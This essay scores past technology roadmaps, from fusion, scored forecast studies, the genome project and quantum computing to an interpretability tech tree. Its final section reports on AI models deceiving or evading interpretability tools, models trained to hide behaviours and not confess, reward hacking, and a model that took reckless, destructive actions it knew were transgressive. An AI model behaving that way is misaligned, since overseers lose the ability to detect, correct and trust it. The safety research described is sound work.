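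Some of that difference may come from ITER's cautious design and the expense of dividing a project among several countries. But PCAST also proposed a smaller international machine to study only ignition, and the $4 billion it allowed as an upper limit was still at least four times ERDA's figure in real terms. If Congress had funded Logic III in full, the programme would probably have run out of money well before it reached a demonstration reactor.

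In 1995 the European Union was also spending about $600 million a year on fusion, and Japan was spending about 30% more than the United States. Together the three spent roughly $1.4 billion a year, which after inflation is about what ERDA had wanted for the US programme alone in the mid-1980s. This is weaker evidence, because the three programmes partly duplicated one another and so could not achieve what a single programme with the same total budget might have.

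Milestones whose machines did get funded are a better test. The most important early one was breakeven, the point at which the fusion reaction releases as much energy as it took to heat the fuel. Researchers call the ratio of energy out to energy in Q, so breakeven is Q = 1. GAO reviewed what officials had told Congress about it. In 1970 they expected to prove by 1980 that magnetic fusion was scientifically feasible. In 1973 they described the programme as slightly ahead of schedule, with breakeven due in the late 1970s, but in 1979 they expected it in the mid-1980s. Forecasts for laser fusion slipped similarly. In 1975 officials promised breakeven in fiscal year 1978, and four years later they expected it between 1984 and 1988.

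These dates slipped even though fusion received almost one and a half times as much funding in the six years to 1979 as in the previous 23 years. GAO said this was because parts of the work were still basic research, so it was "premature to assume that all of the problems" had been found. It asked the Department of Energy to stop describing fusion in ways that suggested commercial power was near. It also noted that even if the programme met every milestone, fusion would not supply much energy until the second quarter of the 21st century.

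Congress funded TFTR, which officials expected to reach breakeven. It produced nearly 11 megawatts of fusion power but never broke even. The best result that PCAST could report in 1995 came from JET, a European tokamak. JET's performance with ordinary hydrogen fuels implied a Q of 0.7 with the fuel a power plant would use. Shankland (2026) acknowledges in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* that no magnetic machine had exceeded Q = 1 by August 2026. Officials had once expected that milestone in the late 1970s.

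Some of the surprises were good. In the 1980s, experimenters accidentally found a way of running a tokamak that roughly doubled how long it held its heat. In TFTR, the particles that fusion produces improved the plasma's confinement by about 25%, which nobody had predicted. Physicists could not reliably calculate what a burning plasma would do, so a date for ignition depended on results that could be better or worse than expected.

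### A laser that was finished on its own terms

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California is the clearest case of a fusion project that did not lack money. Its purpose is mainly military, since tiny fusion explosions help scientists maintain nuclear weapons without testing them, and the defence budget paid for it. Dean says inertial fusion fared much better than magnetic fusion after 1980 for this reason. In 1995 PCAST expected NIF to cost about $1 billion. By 2004 Dean called it a multi-billion-dollar project that aimed to ignite a pellet around 2010.

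Engineers completed the laser in 2009, and it reached ignition in December 2022. The goal in 2004 was to reach ignition in six years, but it took eighteen. Funding and the laser were both in place for the last thirteen of those years. Calculations showed that a pellet would ignite at a given laser energy if it stayed spherical while it collapsed, and researchers had to learn how to keep it spherical. Ignition experiments also had to share the laser with weapons experiments, so a laboratory devoted only to ignition might have been faster, but this seems unlikely to account for most of the delay.

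NIF's result was also further from a working power plant than the word "ignition" might suggest. The pellet released more energy than the laser light delivered to it, but the laser drew far more electricity than the pellet released. A plant would need a much more efficient laser that could fire several times a second.

### ITER's moving start date

ITER's delays have had both kinds of cause, at different times. In 1995 its partners expected first plasma in about 2008 if they agreed to build the reactor. The delays up to 2004 were due to money and politics. The partners could not get past the design stage in the 1990s, mostly for financial reasons according to Dean, and in 2004 they were still choosing between France and Japan as the site.

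In 2006 the partners signed an agreement to build ITER, with first plasma planned for 2016. They later moved this date to 2019 and then to 2025. In 2024 the project's managers announced a new schedule in which research would start in 2034, again ten years away, on a more complete machine than the one they had planned to switch on first. The partners had already committed to paying, so a shortage of funds cannot explain most of this delay. The pandemic and the difficulty of managing contributions from many countries added to it, as did faulty parts that engineers had to repair. These faults arose from building something for the first time, and larger budgets might have eased them but would not have prevented them.

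Lack of funding and technical difficulty therefore both help explain the missed dates. Congress did not fund the 1976 plan, but even with that funding, fusion would very probably have cost more and taken longer than the plan projected. PCAST, which wanted more money for fusion, conceded that the physics and the engineering had both turned out to pose problems of "immense complexity and difficulty". The two causes also reinforced each other. As the work got harder, it became more expensive, and fewer politicians wanted to pay for it. Fusion Energy Base attributes the 1996 cut both to pressure in Congress for a balanced budget and to a realisation that a tokamak power plant would cost too much with the technology of the time.

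This affects how to read any date that assumes a particular budget. The planners treated funding as a choice for outsiders to make, but in practice it depended on oil prices, election results and how well the research was going. Anyone who relied on the 1998 date was assuming that Congress would fund the work for twenty years in a row and that the machines would then work on time. ERDA's planners had been open about the funding assumption, but excusing the missed date for that reason ignores the assumption about the machines.

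### Has fusion always been 30 years away?

In *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023) used 45 published statements from 1986 to 2022 to check the old joke that fusion is 30 years away and always will be. They fitted a curve to the statements about a first plant that would supply electricity to the grid. According to the curve, such a plant was 19.3 years away in 1992, 28.3 in 2002, 27.8 in 2012 and 17.8 in 2022. They conclude that the joke is wrong and that progress is speeding up.

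Adding each wait to its year gives the date that people were expecting.

| Year of estimate | Years away | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 | 2011 |
| 2002 | 28.3 | 2030 |
| 2012 | 27.8 | 2040 |
| 2022 | 17.8 | 2040 |

On these figures, the expected date moved almost thirty years later over two decades, then stayed the same for a decade. The data barely support this change in trend. Only one statement about a first plant predates 2000, and the figure of 19.3 years depends largely on that remark from 1989.

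Takeda and colleagues also fitted straight lines to the expected waits. In their results table, the wait shrinks by 0.25 years per calendar year for a first plant and by 0.43 for a commercial one, though one sentence of the article swaps the two figures. Neither trend is statistically significant (p = 0.21 and 0.17). If there were no real trend, one at least this strong would still appear by chance about a fifth or a sixth of the time. Even if the slopes are right, the predicted dates are receding, because a date stays fixed only if the wait shrinks by a full year every year. If the wait shrinks by only 0.25 years per year, the date moves nine months later annually.

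The larger problem is that some of the statements counted as forecasts were not forecasts. About a dozen are versions of the joke, such as "Fusion has been 50 years away since I was a boy". Takeda and colleagues included them because they reasoned that writers who repeat a number probably share the sentiment behind it. They also counted company hopes for the 2030s "at the earliest" as an estimate of eight years. Another entry is recorded as a 2005 forecast that a demonstration plant was 20 years away. It comes from a passage in Dean's history about how the government abandoned the 2025 target that the federal panel had recommended in 1990.

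The 45 statements are most useful as a record of optimism about fusion, which fell in the 1990s and returned in the 2010s, when private companies began to attract large investments. They are much less useful for judging whether fusion experts forecast well, because they mix real predictions with targets, earliest possible dates and jokes, and none of the plants has a completion date to compare them with.

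### The private companies' dates

Private investors have now paid for another round of roadmaps, with much shorter horizons. *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), a Massachusetts Institute of Technology spinout, had raised $4 billion by August 2026. CFS estimates that this is about 30% of all capital raised by fusion companies, which implies a total of around $13 billion. After inflation, that is only about a fifth of what ERDA wanted, and dozens of companies share it, but the leading ones can hardly claim that their next machines are unfunded.

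Helion, a fusion company, has made the boldest promises. In 2023 it agreed to supply Microsoft with electricity from a 50-megawatt plant by 2028, when most of its rivals were aiming for the 2030s. It had also announced that Polaris, its seventh prototype, could demonstrate net electricity (generating more than it uses) as soon as 2024, but Polaris missed that date. Helion (2026) reported in February that Polaris had heated plasma to 150 million degrees and achieved fusion with the fuel that most power plant designs use, both firsts for a private company. These are real technical milestones, but neither is a demonstration of net electricity.

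Helion's wording changed as the dates came closer. In September 2024, Helion executive Jackie Siebens told a Senate committee that the company was on track to have a commercially operating plant in 2028 (American Institute of Physics, *After Latest ITER Delay, Senators Quiz Fusion Experts over Commercial Reactor Timelines*, 2024). In February 2026, chief executive David Kirtley told Fortune (2026) that it was still on schedule for "first electrons to the grid in 2028", but called this an aggressive milestone. At that point, Helion had not begun to assemble Orion's reactor.

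Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, compared older and newer versions of the company's website. During 2026, Helion removed a prediction that Orion would begin producing electricity by 2028. It now promises that Orion will "begin initial operations in 2028", but does not define initial operations. Helion also changed the goal for Polaris from "net electricity" to "demonstrating electricity from fusion", which the machine could meet while using far more power than it generated. Helion explained that the industry had no clear definition of net electricity. Siebens said at a conference that Orion would not reach its full 50 megawatts in 2028, and Neuhauser reports that full power will not come before 2029 or 2030.

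In fairness, Helion had always allowed time to build up to full power. As Siebens described it, the contract requires the plant to connect to the grid and start operating by the end of 2028, but it is unclear whether operating includes delivering electricity. Like the names of chip generations, this milestone is hard to miss, because the plant could meet it on time without supplying anything useful.

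Some physicists doubt that Helion's approach can work. Timothée Nicolas has calculated that a reactor like Polaris would probably not produce enough fusion energy to make up for its losses. Helion's design also requires the fuel's nuclei to stay much hotter than its electrons, but Karl Lackner found that they probably would not in a power plant. The company replies that it can recover energy before the fuel cools, and more efficiently than its critics assume. A week after Neuhauser's article, Stiffler (2026) reported in *Helion funding round grows to $500M amid uncertainty* that the company had raised more money from investors.

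CFS has a more conventional design and a clearer milestone. It is building a compact tokamak called SPARC, with unusually strong magnets, to exceed Q = 1 and eventually Q = 10. CFS originally planned to have SPARC running in 2025. In late August 2026 Shankland, who writes for CFS, said it would start operating "in coming months", so it is at least a year or so late. That is a modest slip for such a machine, and CFS had by then tested 13 of the large magnets that outside experts had seen as the main risk. World Nuclear News gives a date of the early 2030s for ARC, the 400-megawatt power plant CFS wants to build next.

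SPARC's first runs will only produce a plasma, and the operators will then raise the power step by step, so switching it on will not show whether the physics works as planned. The main test is whether SPARC reaches a Q above 1, which no tokamak has done. Outsiders will be able to check the result against a number that CFS fixed in advance.

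## What do larger collections of technology forecasts show?

The forecasts for chips and fusion became famous partly because chips went so well and fusion so badly, so they are a poor guide to how technology forecasts usually turn out. Several researchers have scored larger collections of forecasts and found success rates from 14% to 89%, but much of that spread comes from differences in how they defined success.

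### Five scored collections

In a study for the US Department of Defense, Fye and colleagues applied their 30% rule to about 300 technology forecasts and got some of the lowest scores. Carie Mullins, a co-author, later led a follow-up for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that wanted to know how far to trust long-range forecasts. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) applied the same rule to forecasts made at least ten years ahead. The forecasts came from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, and covered population, the economy and natural resources as well as technology.

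Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, assessed forecasts from a single book, *The Year 2000*, in which the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations in 1967 that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Eight experts rated each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made them wonder what the forecasters were thinking. A forecast passed if its average rating was 2 or lower.

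The largest collection comes from the Japanese government, which has surveyed experts about every five years since 1971 using the Delphi method. The experts answer the same questions at least twice and see a summary of everyone's answers before they answer again, so their opinions tend to converge. The median answer becomes the forecast. Expert panels checked the first five surveys in 2009, and Yokoo (2011) reports their findings in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*

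The table adds the 81 military forecasts that Kott and Perconti collected.

| Study | Forecasts | What counted as a success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | About 300, on technology | Happened within 30% of the horizon around the predicted year | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435, on many subjects | Same rule | 35% overall, 37% for technology |
| Albright | 100, made in 1967 for 2000 | Average mark of 2 or better | About 45% |
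| Kott and Perconti | 81, made in the 1990s for 2020 | Existed by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |
| Yokoo | About 4,300, from 1971 to 1992 | Fully or partly realised by 2009 | About 70% |

### "By this date" or "near this date"

Kott and Perconti checked whether a technology existed by the forecast date, while Fye and colleagues checked whether it arrived near that date. A 1996 forecast that a weapon would exist in 2020 has a 24-year horizon, so the 30% window runs from about 2013 to 2027. If the weapon appeared in 2005, Kott and Perconti would give the forecast full marks and Fye and colleagues would fail it. If it appeared in 2025, the results would be reversed.

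Kott and Perconti's question is closer to what a planner wants to know, because someone who needs a technology by a certain date usually doesn't mind if it comes early. It is also an easier test, because a forecaster can do well by predicting technologies that almost exist already or by choosing a distant date.

Mullins found success rates of 34% for forecasts ten years ahead, 33% for 11 to 20 years and 36% for more than 20 years, and concluded that no time frame was more accurate than another. But the 30% rule allows longer-range forecasts a wider window, so a level success rate means that the typical error in years grows with the time frame.

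It is harder to explain why Mullins found about 35% success for long-horizon forecasts when Kott and Perconti report only 14% from Fye and colleagues. The rule was the same, and Mullins's technology forecasts did no worse than the others. The choice of documents probably matters most. Among the eight documents from which Mullins's team verified at least 28 forecasts, success ranged from 16% for a 1964 study by the RAND research institute to 68% for a NASA report on space, so a different selection could easily double or halve the overall rate.

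Kott and Perconti's results show how much the accuracy rate depends on the scoring standard. Their assessors made 637 judgments, with an average mark of 0.76 out of 1. The rate is 81% if a forecast needs at least half marks to count as correct, and 73% if it needs more than half. Kott and Perconti also asked whether each forecast pointed to a line of research that had advanced significantly and still attracted investment. At least 72 of the 81 did, which is the source of the 89% figure. That standard may suit a manager choosing what to fund, but it is far too loose for judging dates, since the 1976 plan for a fusion reactor by 1998 would pass it.

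### How much partial credit matters

*Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (Institute for Future Engineering, 未来工学研究所, 2011) counts fully and partly realized forecasts separately in the Japanese surveys. Each row gives the results of a check about 20 years after the survey.

| Survey | Checked in | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 1971 | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
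| Second, 1977 | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third, 1982 | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth, 1987 | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth, 1992 | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The fifth survey scores 68% if partial successes are counted and 10% if they are not. The panels could call a topic partly realised if some of it had come true, or if it had come true from some points of view. Yokoo lists 13 topics from the 1992 survey that arrived more than five years early, all of them only partly realised. They include tourist flights around the Earth by spaceship and an explanation of how thought relates to neural activity, though few neuroscientists in 2009 would have said they had such an explanation.

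The falling share of full successes may reflect changes in the survey topics rather than worse forecasting by Japanese experts. The institute classified about 24% of the topics in the first survey as short-term, but fewer than 2% of those in the fifth. Later surveys also included more questions about when a technology would be in widespread use, which depends on society as well as on engineers. Judges found these topics hard to assess and often marked them as partly realised.

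None of these figures measures whether the dates were right. The surveys looked 30 years ahead, so some topics were not yet due after 20 years. Others arrived early, including 29 of 46 life-science topics that the 1992 survey expected after 2010 but that were at least partly realised by the end of 2009. The panels did not compare predicted years with actual ones because it was often difficult to say when something had happened. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023) covered 1,596 topics and again found that about 70% were at least partly realised, but this figure does not measure the accuracy of the dates either.

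Forecast dates do slip when the surveys return to the same topic. In 1977, the experts expected a treatment that prevents cancer from spreading to arrive by 1993. In 1982 two panels said 1999 and 2003, in 1987 they said 2002 and 2005, and in 1992 they said 2007 and 2011. In all four surveys, the treatment was 15 to 21 years away. The ninth survey, in 2009, forecast that such a drug would be developed in 2023 and in general use in 2032.

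### Vague forecasts and missing ones

Before judging whether a forecast came true, a scorer has to decide what it meant. Mullins's team needed at least moderate interpretation for 41% of the forecasts it verified, and none for only 22%. The 1964 RAND study predicted that armies would have a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament" by 1984, but bazookas, which seemed to fit that description, had been in use since 1942. The researchers assessing this forecast assumed they must have misunderstood it. Albright's judges largely agreed about the forecast of television broadcasts direct from satellites to homes, but split over the one about "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

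Kott and Perconti added to this problem by removing the conditions that forecasters had attached to their forecasts. Their collection also contains contradictory forecasts. One author said that electromagnetic guns would operate on an aircraft, and another said that they would not be available on any ground or air platform. These can't both be right, so the collection could never have scored 100%.

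Kott and Perconti published their results in 2018, two years before the date the forecasts were for. They would have wrongly marked down a forecast of a weapon that was completed in 2019, and an assessor might have given credit for one that seemed certain to be ready in time. Scoring early probably made little difference over horizons of 20 years or more. They scored every forecast on the list, not only those that had already come true, so the results avoid the worst of the bias that Lehmann describes.

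Forecasts that nobody can check are a larger problem. Mullins's team found 761 forecasts that were specific enough to assess but could verify only 435, of which 152 succeeded. If the other 326 had all failed, the success rate would be 20% instead of 35%, and if they had all succeeded, it would be 63%. Neither extreme is likely, but the gap between them is wider than most of the differences the study reports between methods or subjects.

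None of the five studies counts the technologies that forecasters failed to predict. Kott and Perconti consider this perhaps their most serious limitation. Even a forecast that names the right technology can miss a breakthrough. In Japan's sixth survey, experts predicted that it would be possible to clone livestock from ordinary body cells in 2015. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned this way, in February 1997, just after the experts had answered. Yokoo points out that a median doesn't show the opinions of the few experts who expect such a breakthrough.

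Muehlhauser (2019) reviewed several of these studies in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* and concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from them. He objected that the forecasts were vaguely worded and rarely included probabilities, and that scorers had no good baseline for comparison. A baseline matters because forecasters can easily get 90% right by predicting only what everyone already expects. Mullins did compare each method with an "uninformed guess" and found that all of them did better, but Muehlhauser, who had commissioned the study, was not convinced by how it modelled guessing.

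### What the studies agree on

Comparisons within a study are more trustworthy than comparisons between studies, because the same people scored all the forecasts by the same rule. The most consistent finding is that forecasts about computing and information are more accurate than forecasts about other technologies. Albright's judges rated about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication as correct, and fewer than half in every other field. Kott and Perconti found an average accuracy of 0.87 for technologies that gather, process or disrupt information, and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection. A gap this large is unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.004, or 0.035 if half marks count as failures). In the Japanese surveys, computing and communications had a high share of full successes, while transport and energy did badly.

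Albright's explanation is that computers and communication equipment had been getting steadily cheaper and more capable for years by 1967, so forecasters could extend a trend. This fits the record of the chip roadmaps, where feature size followed a trend but new tools did not. It remains a hypothesis, though, and Kott and Perconti call the reasons for the gap "far from obvious". Some software advances have also been hard to predict. Respondents to the 1992 Japanese survey expected that methods for quickly producing large, error-free software would exist by 2009, but the panels marked this as unrealised because of technical difficulty.

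*The Year 2000* is also a rare case in which the forecasters said how confident they were. Kahn and Wiener wrote that for each of the 100 innovations one could find a responsible opinion that it was very likely by 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these opinions. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, takes this to mean that they expected 90–95 of the innovations to arrive. About 45 did. The wording is somewhat ambiguous, but the book gives some innovations on a second, "less likely" list odds as high as five to one in favour, or 83%, so anything on the main list should have been more probable than that. On either reading, Kahn and Wiener were badly overconfident.

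### Do trends beat experts?

Mullins found that 48% of forecasts based on quantitative trends succeeded, compared with 16% of those based on expert opinion. However, almost all of the expert forecasts came from the 1964 RAND study, which was one of the vaguest documents. Reports that used trends also had uneven results, with NASA's space report scoring 68% and a United Nations report on agriculture scoring 20%. The study therefore cannot separate the effect of the method from the effects of the forecasters and their subjects. Fye and colleagues found that expert opinion was best for predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best for predicting when.

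Energy costs allow a fairer test, because experts and simple models have forecast the same numbers. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*, checked both kinds of forecast against the actual 2019 costs of six technologies. In some of the models, costs fall by a constant percentage every year. Others use Wright's law, under which costs fall by a constant percentage each time total production doubles. If that percentage is 20, a $100 device will cost $80 after one doubling and $64 after two.

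The models' ranges contained the true cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' central estimates were closer to it. Both groups still underestimated progress for almost every technology. The models also need past measurements to extrapolate from, so they can forecast the price of a solar panel but not the year in which someone will invent a new kind of panel.

### Readiness and delay

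Technology readiness levels can also help predict delay, since a project that starts with unproven parts has more left to discover. *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk, and Slippage in Spacecraft Design* (Dubos, Saleh and Braun, 2008) tested this with data from past NASA programmes. The average percentage schedule overrun fell steeply with each additional level of readiness at the start of a programme.

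This is useful to a planner because the starting level is known in advance, unlike most causes of delay. It suggests that a milestone that depends on a tested prototype deserves more trust than one with the same date that depends on a laboratory result. However, the evidence comes from spacecraft that somebody had already decided to build, so it leaves out ideas that never got beyond the first few levels. The true risk at the bottom of the scale is therefore probably higher than the average overrun suggests.

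### A plan that finished early

The Human Genome Project is the best-known example of a large government research plan that finished ahead of schedule. The US National Institutes of Health and Department of Energy set out its first goals in *Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance* (1990). They planned to sequence human DNA by 2005, with 15 years of work at about $200 million a year. In April 2003 the project's leaders announced they had finished, more than two years early and within budget.

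Researchers finished the genetic map, which shows how landmarks in the DNA are inherited together, in 1994, a year ahead of schedule. The first plan also called for a physical map by 1995, with a marker about every 100,000 letters of DNA, but that took until about 1998. Researchers still finished the sequence early because they had time to recover from the delay and because sequencing became faster and cheaper.

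The Human Genome Project had several advantages that fusion lacked. Scientists had known how to read DNA since the 1970s, so the main task was to do it on a much larger scale. Congress also kept funding the project. In 1998 it gained a competitor when the biologist Craig Venter announced that a new company, later named Celera, would sequence the genome within three years. That autumn, *New Goals for the U.S. Human Genome Project* (Collins, Patrinos and colleagues, 1998) set an earlier finishing date of 2003 for the public project.

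Whether the project was early depends on what "finished" means. The 2003 sequence covered about 99% of the regions that contain genes, but left out roughly 8% of the whole genome, mostly repetitive stretches that the machines of the time could not piece together. Nurk and colleagues filled these gaps with newer technology in *The complete sequence of a human genome* (2022). Measured against the literal aim of a complete sequence, the project was about 17 years late. The 2003 version was good enough for most of what biologists wanted to do, so it seems fairer to call the project early, though a strict scorer could reasonably disagree.

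### The quantum computing roadmap

Quantum computers store information in qubits, which are so easily disturbed that a useful machine has to correct its own errors. It does this by spreading the information in one "logical" qubit over several physical ones. In 2002 a panel of physicists wrote a roadmap for the field for a US intelligence research agency, and updated it in 2004 as *A Quantum Information Science and Technology Roadmap*. The 2004 version set goals for 2007 of encoding a logical qubit, correcting its errors repeatedly, and transferring its state accurately to another set of physical qubits. The goal for 2012 was to implement a concatenated code, in which one error-correcting code sits inside another.

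Experimenters could already encode a qubit when the updated roadmap appeared, and the roadmap put repeated error correction three years away, in 2007. *Experimental Repetitive Quantum Error Correction* (Schindler et al., 2011) demonstrated it for one of the two basic kinds of error, and *Realization of Real-Time Fault-Tolerant Quantum Error Correction* (Ryan-Anderson et al., 2021) demonstrated it for both. The milestone was therefore four years late if correcting one kind of error is enough, and fourteen years late if both are required.

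*Experimental Implementation of a Concatenated Quantum Error-Correcting Code* (Boulant and colleagues, 2005) had already met the literal wording of the 2012 goal, using four atomic nuclei in a liquid and correcting only a limited kind of error. A scorer who read only the headline would mark the goal as met seven years early. But the roadmap described a machine with about 50 physical qubits, running a simple algorithm on several logical qubits with all the operations that reliable computing requires. Nothing close to that existed in 2012. In December 2023, a Harvard-led team ran algorithms on up to 48 logical qubits (*Logical quantum processor based on reconfigurable atom arrays*, Bluvstein and colleagues), but mostly detected errors and discarded the faulty runs instead of correcting errors repeatedly. By the roadmap's fuller description, the milestone was more than a decade late.

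## How far has interpretability research climbed its best-known tech tree?

The best-known roadmap for AI interpretability has no dates, unlike the quantum computing roadmap, which put a year on each goal. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher now at the AI company Anthropic, published it in 2022 as a tech tree with eight levels. The levels run from explaining individual parts of a model, which researchers could already do in some cases, to training the deception out of a model that is actively hiding it.

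A roadmap without dates can't be wrong about timing, but it can still put steps in the wrong order or leave some out. Hubinger expected his tree to be wrong in various ways and encouraged others to draw their own.

### How the tree is organised

A researcher can achieve what Hubinger calls best-case transparency by explaining what one component of a model does, and can choose an easy one. Worst-case transparency covers the whole model, including the components that are hard to explain. Similarly, an accountant may be able to explain one entry in a company's books without being able to certify that the rest are free of fraud.

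The tree also distinguishes tools by how they relate to training, which adjusts the numbers inside a model in many small steps to improve its score on some task. Researchers can use a tool to inspect the finished model, or to study the training steps and learn why the model turned out as it did. They can also make the tool's findings part of the score, but this works only if the tool is robust to training, meaning that it stays accurate even when the model is trained on its findings. Suppose a tool finds that a model has the goal of getting gold coins, and the developers then reward the model whenever the tool doesn't detect that goal. Training removes the goal if the tool is robust, but otherwise may leave it in a form that the tool can't detect.

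The last distinction is between deceptive models, which may try to evade the tools, and all others. Together these distinctions produce a grid.

| What the tool must cover | Inspecting the finished model | Understanding its training | Training on the tool's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of a model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
| All of a non-deceptive model | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
| All of a deceptive model | No separate level | Level 7 | Level 8 |

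Broadly, each level requires the ones above it and to its left, but those alone are not enough to reach it. Hubinger left one cell empty because he suspected that the only way to check a deceptive model is to understand how it was trained. A reader pointed out that this rests on an intuition. Level 7 might well be enough for inspecting a deceptive model, but that doesn't make it the only way.

### Explaining parts of a model: levels 1 to 3

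Success at level 1 would mean researchers could reliably explain most of the important parts of most trained models. Hubinger thought scale was the only obstacle. More people using existing methods could do it for a few important models, but doing it quickly for any model would require automation.

Circuit tracing is the method closest to this goal. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations. Researchers break these down into features that correspond to recognisable things, such as a place or a type of error, and trace which features contributed to a particular answer. For example, a model asked for the capital of the state that contains Oakland might activate features for California before answering "Sacramento". Researchers draw these steps as a diagram called an attribution graph. In 2025, the researchers who developed the method estimated that these graphs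 gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried.

An attribution graph is hard to read until someone has sorted its features into groups, which takes a lot of time. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used a language model to do the sorting. On 100 questions like the one about Oakland, their method found the intermediate step in 97, and its groups scored as well as human-made ones on automated tests of interpretability. They then annotated 1,000 graphs and had a language model flag the ones worth a person's attention. *ADAG* (2026) automates the whole process. It finds the important features and groups them by role, then one language model proposes a label for each group and another scores the label.

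This is the automation that Hubinger thought level 1 would need. But the 97% success rate doesn't replace the earlier figure of a quarter, because everyone knew in advance what the intermediate step should be. Explaining an answer is much harder when nobody knows what to look for.

Newer tools produce explanations in words. Anthropic concedes in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) that the outputs of its earlier tools "don't speak for themselves". *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), which Hubinger co-authored, presents an alternative. One language model writes a description of an activation, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. A close match shows that the description captured much of the information in the activation, though some of its sentences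 may still be false.

Fluent descriptions can still be useless for explaining behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Would this change your answer?*, using odd behaviours that nobody had trained into the models. In one case, a model misread a short piece of code that generates random numbers because the inputs were named "max" and "min". It gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

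Karvonen and colleagues collected many such experiments and asked another AI system to predict whether the edit in each would change the behaviour. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if its rate moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the rate moved by at most 15. Some predictors saw only the original exchange. Others could also use one of three interpretability tools, including natural language autoencoders, up to five times.

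None of the tools improved the predictions. The result was the same for two target models and for predictors from three companies, and it held after an AI system searched overnight for better ways to use each tool. All four researchers had helped to develop at least one of the tools, so they had no obvious reason to want the tools to fail. The tools' output usually mentioned both the thing edited and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. When an edit changed the behaviour, the autoencoder's output stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

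The test covered only tools that read activations. It excluded tools that alter a model's internals, because a predictor could have used them to more or less run the experiment. It also left out attribution graphs, which are meant to show how one feature leads to another. The test is therefore strong evidence against some popular tools, but weaker evidence about circuit tracing.

Developers do use these methods on their newest models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes several person-weeks of interpretability work on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The company also ran most of its important safety tests twice, once normally and once while suppressing internal signals that might lead the model to believe it was being tested. *White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary of the safety documentation for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, lists "strategic manipulation" and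 "avoiding suspicion" among the features Anthropic examined. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internals indicated that it was aware these actions were transgressive.

Level 1 is therefore partly complete. Researchers can explain some parts of even the newest models well enough to help with safety decisions, but they are nowhere near explaining most of the important parts of most models.

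At Level 2, researchers could also explain most of the important steps by which a model develops during training, including what in the data caused them. When Hubinger drew the tree, researchers had recently found that language models change abruptly during training, acquiring components that continue repeated patterns. If "A" was followed by "B" earlier in a text, these components predict "B" the next time "A" appears.

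Some later progress concerns fine-tuning, a short extra round of training that changes a model's behaviour. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which simple interpretability tools revealed some of the text used to fine-tune a model. This falls far short of explaining the main training run. Researchers have learned more about why training produces bad habits, but mostly by observing behaviour. Anthropic thinks the most likely source of dangerous goals in the near future is reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing the task properly. Its evidence came largely from training altered models and testing what they did, which didn't require explaining the individual steps of training.

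Level 3 is the ability to train a model on a tool's output without ruining the tool. In 2022 Hubinger described progress on this as essentially nonexistent. He expected level 3 to require level 2, because someone who understands why training changed a particular number can see whether the change made the model more transparent or exploited a flaw in the tool.

Researchers have since studied training models against interpretability tools. The training sometimes removes the unwanted behaviour and sometimes teaches the model to pass the check while keeping the behaviour. A tool that fails this unpredictably is not robust, and nobody has shown how to make a robust one.

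*AuditBench* provides indirect evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues gave models hidden behaviours and then trained them not to confess when questioned. Tools for examining a model's internals helped auditors find the behaviour in some models where this training was light, but often made auditors less successful where it was stronger. The training targeted confessions rather than the tools, and training directly on a tool's findings might well make the tool even less useful.

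For now, developers mostly manage without level 3 by keeping their checks out of training. Anthropic kept the scenarios from its alignment tests out of Claude Opus 4.6's training, and does not directly reward its models for making their written reasoning look a particular way. This protects the checks, but developers then can't use them to correct a model directly.

### Checking the whole model: levels 4 to 6

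At level 4, researchers could reliably tell whether any non-deceptive model contained a given structure or property. For example, they could tell whether it had learned a particular fact or was using a particular kind of algorithm, even if they had no input that would reveal this.

The usual way to measure progress is an auditing game. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Hubinger's earlier account of a leading interpretability researcher's opinions, describes an early version. One researcher secretly alters an image classifier, perhaps to label any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another has to work out what changed by looking inside the network, without seeing its mistakes. Hubinger recommended such games because the auditor can't choose an easy part of the model to explain.

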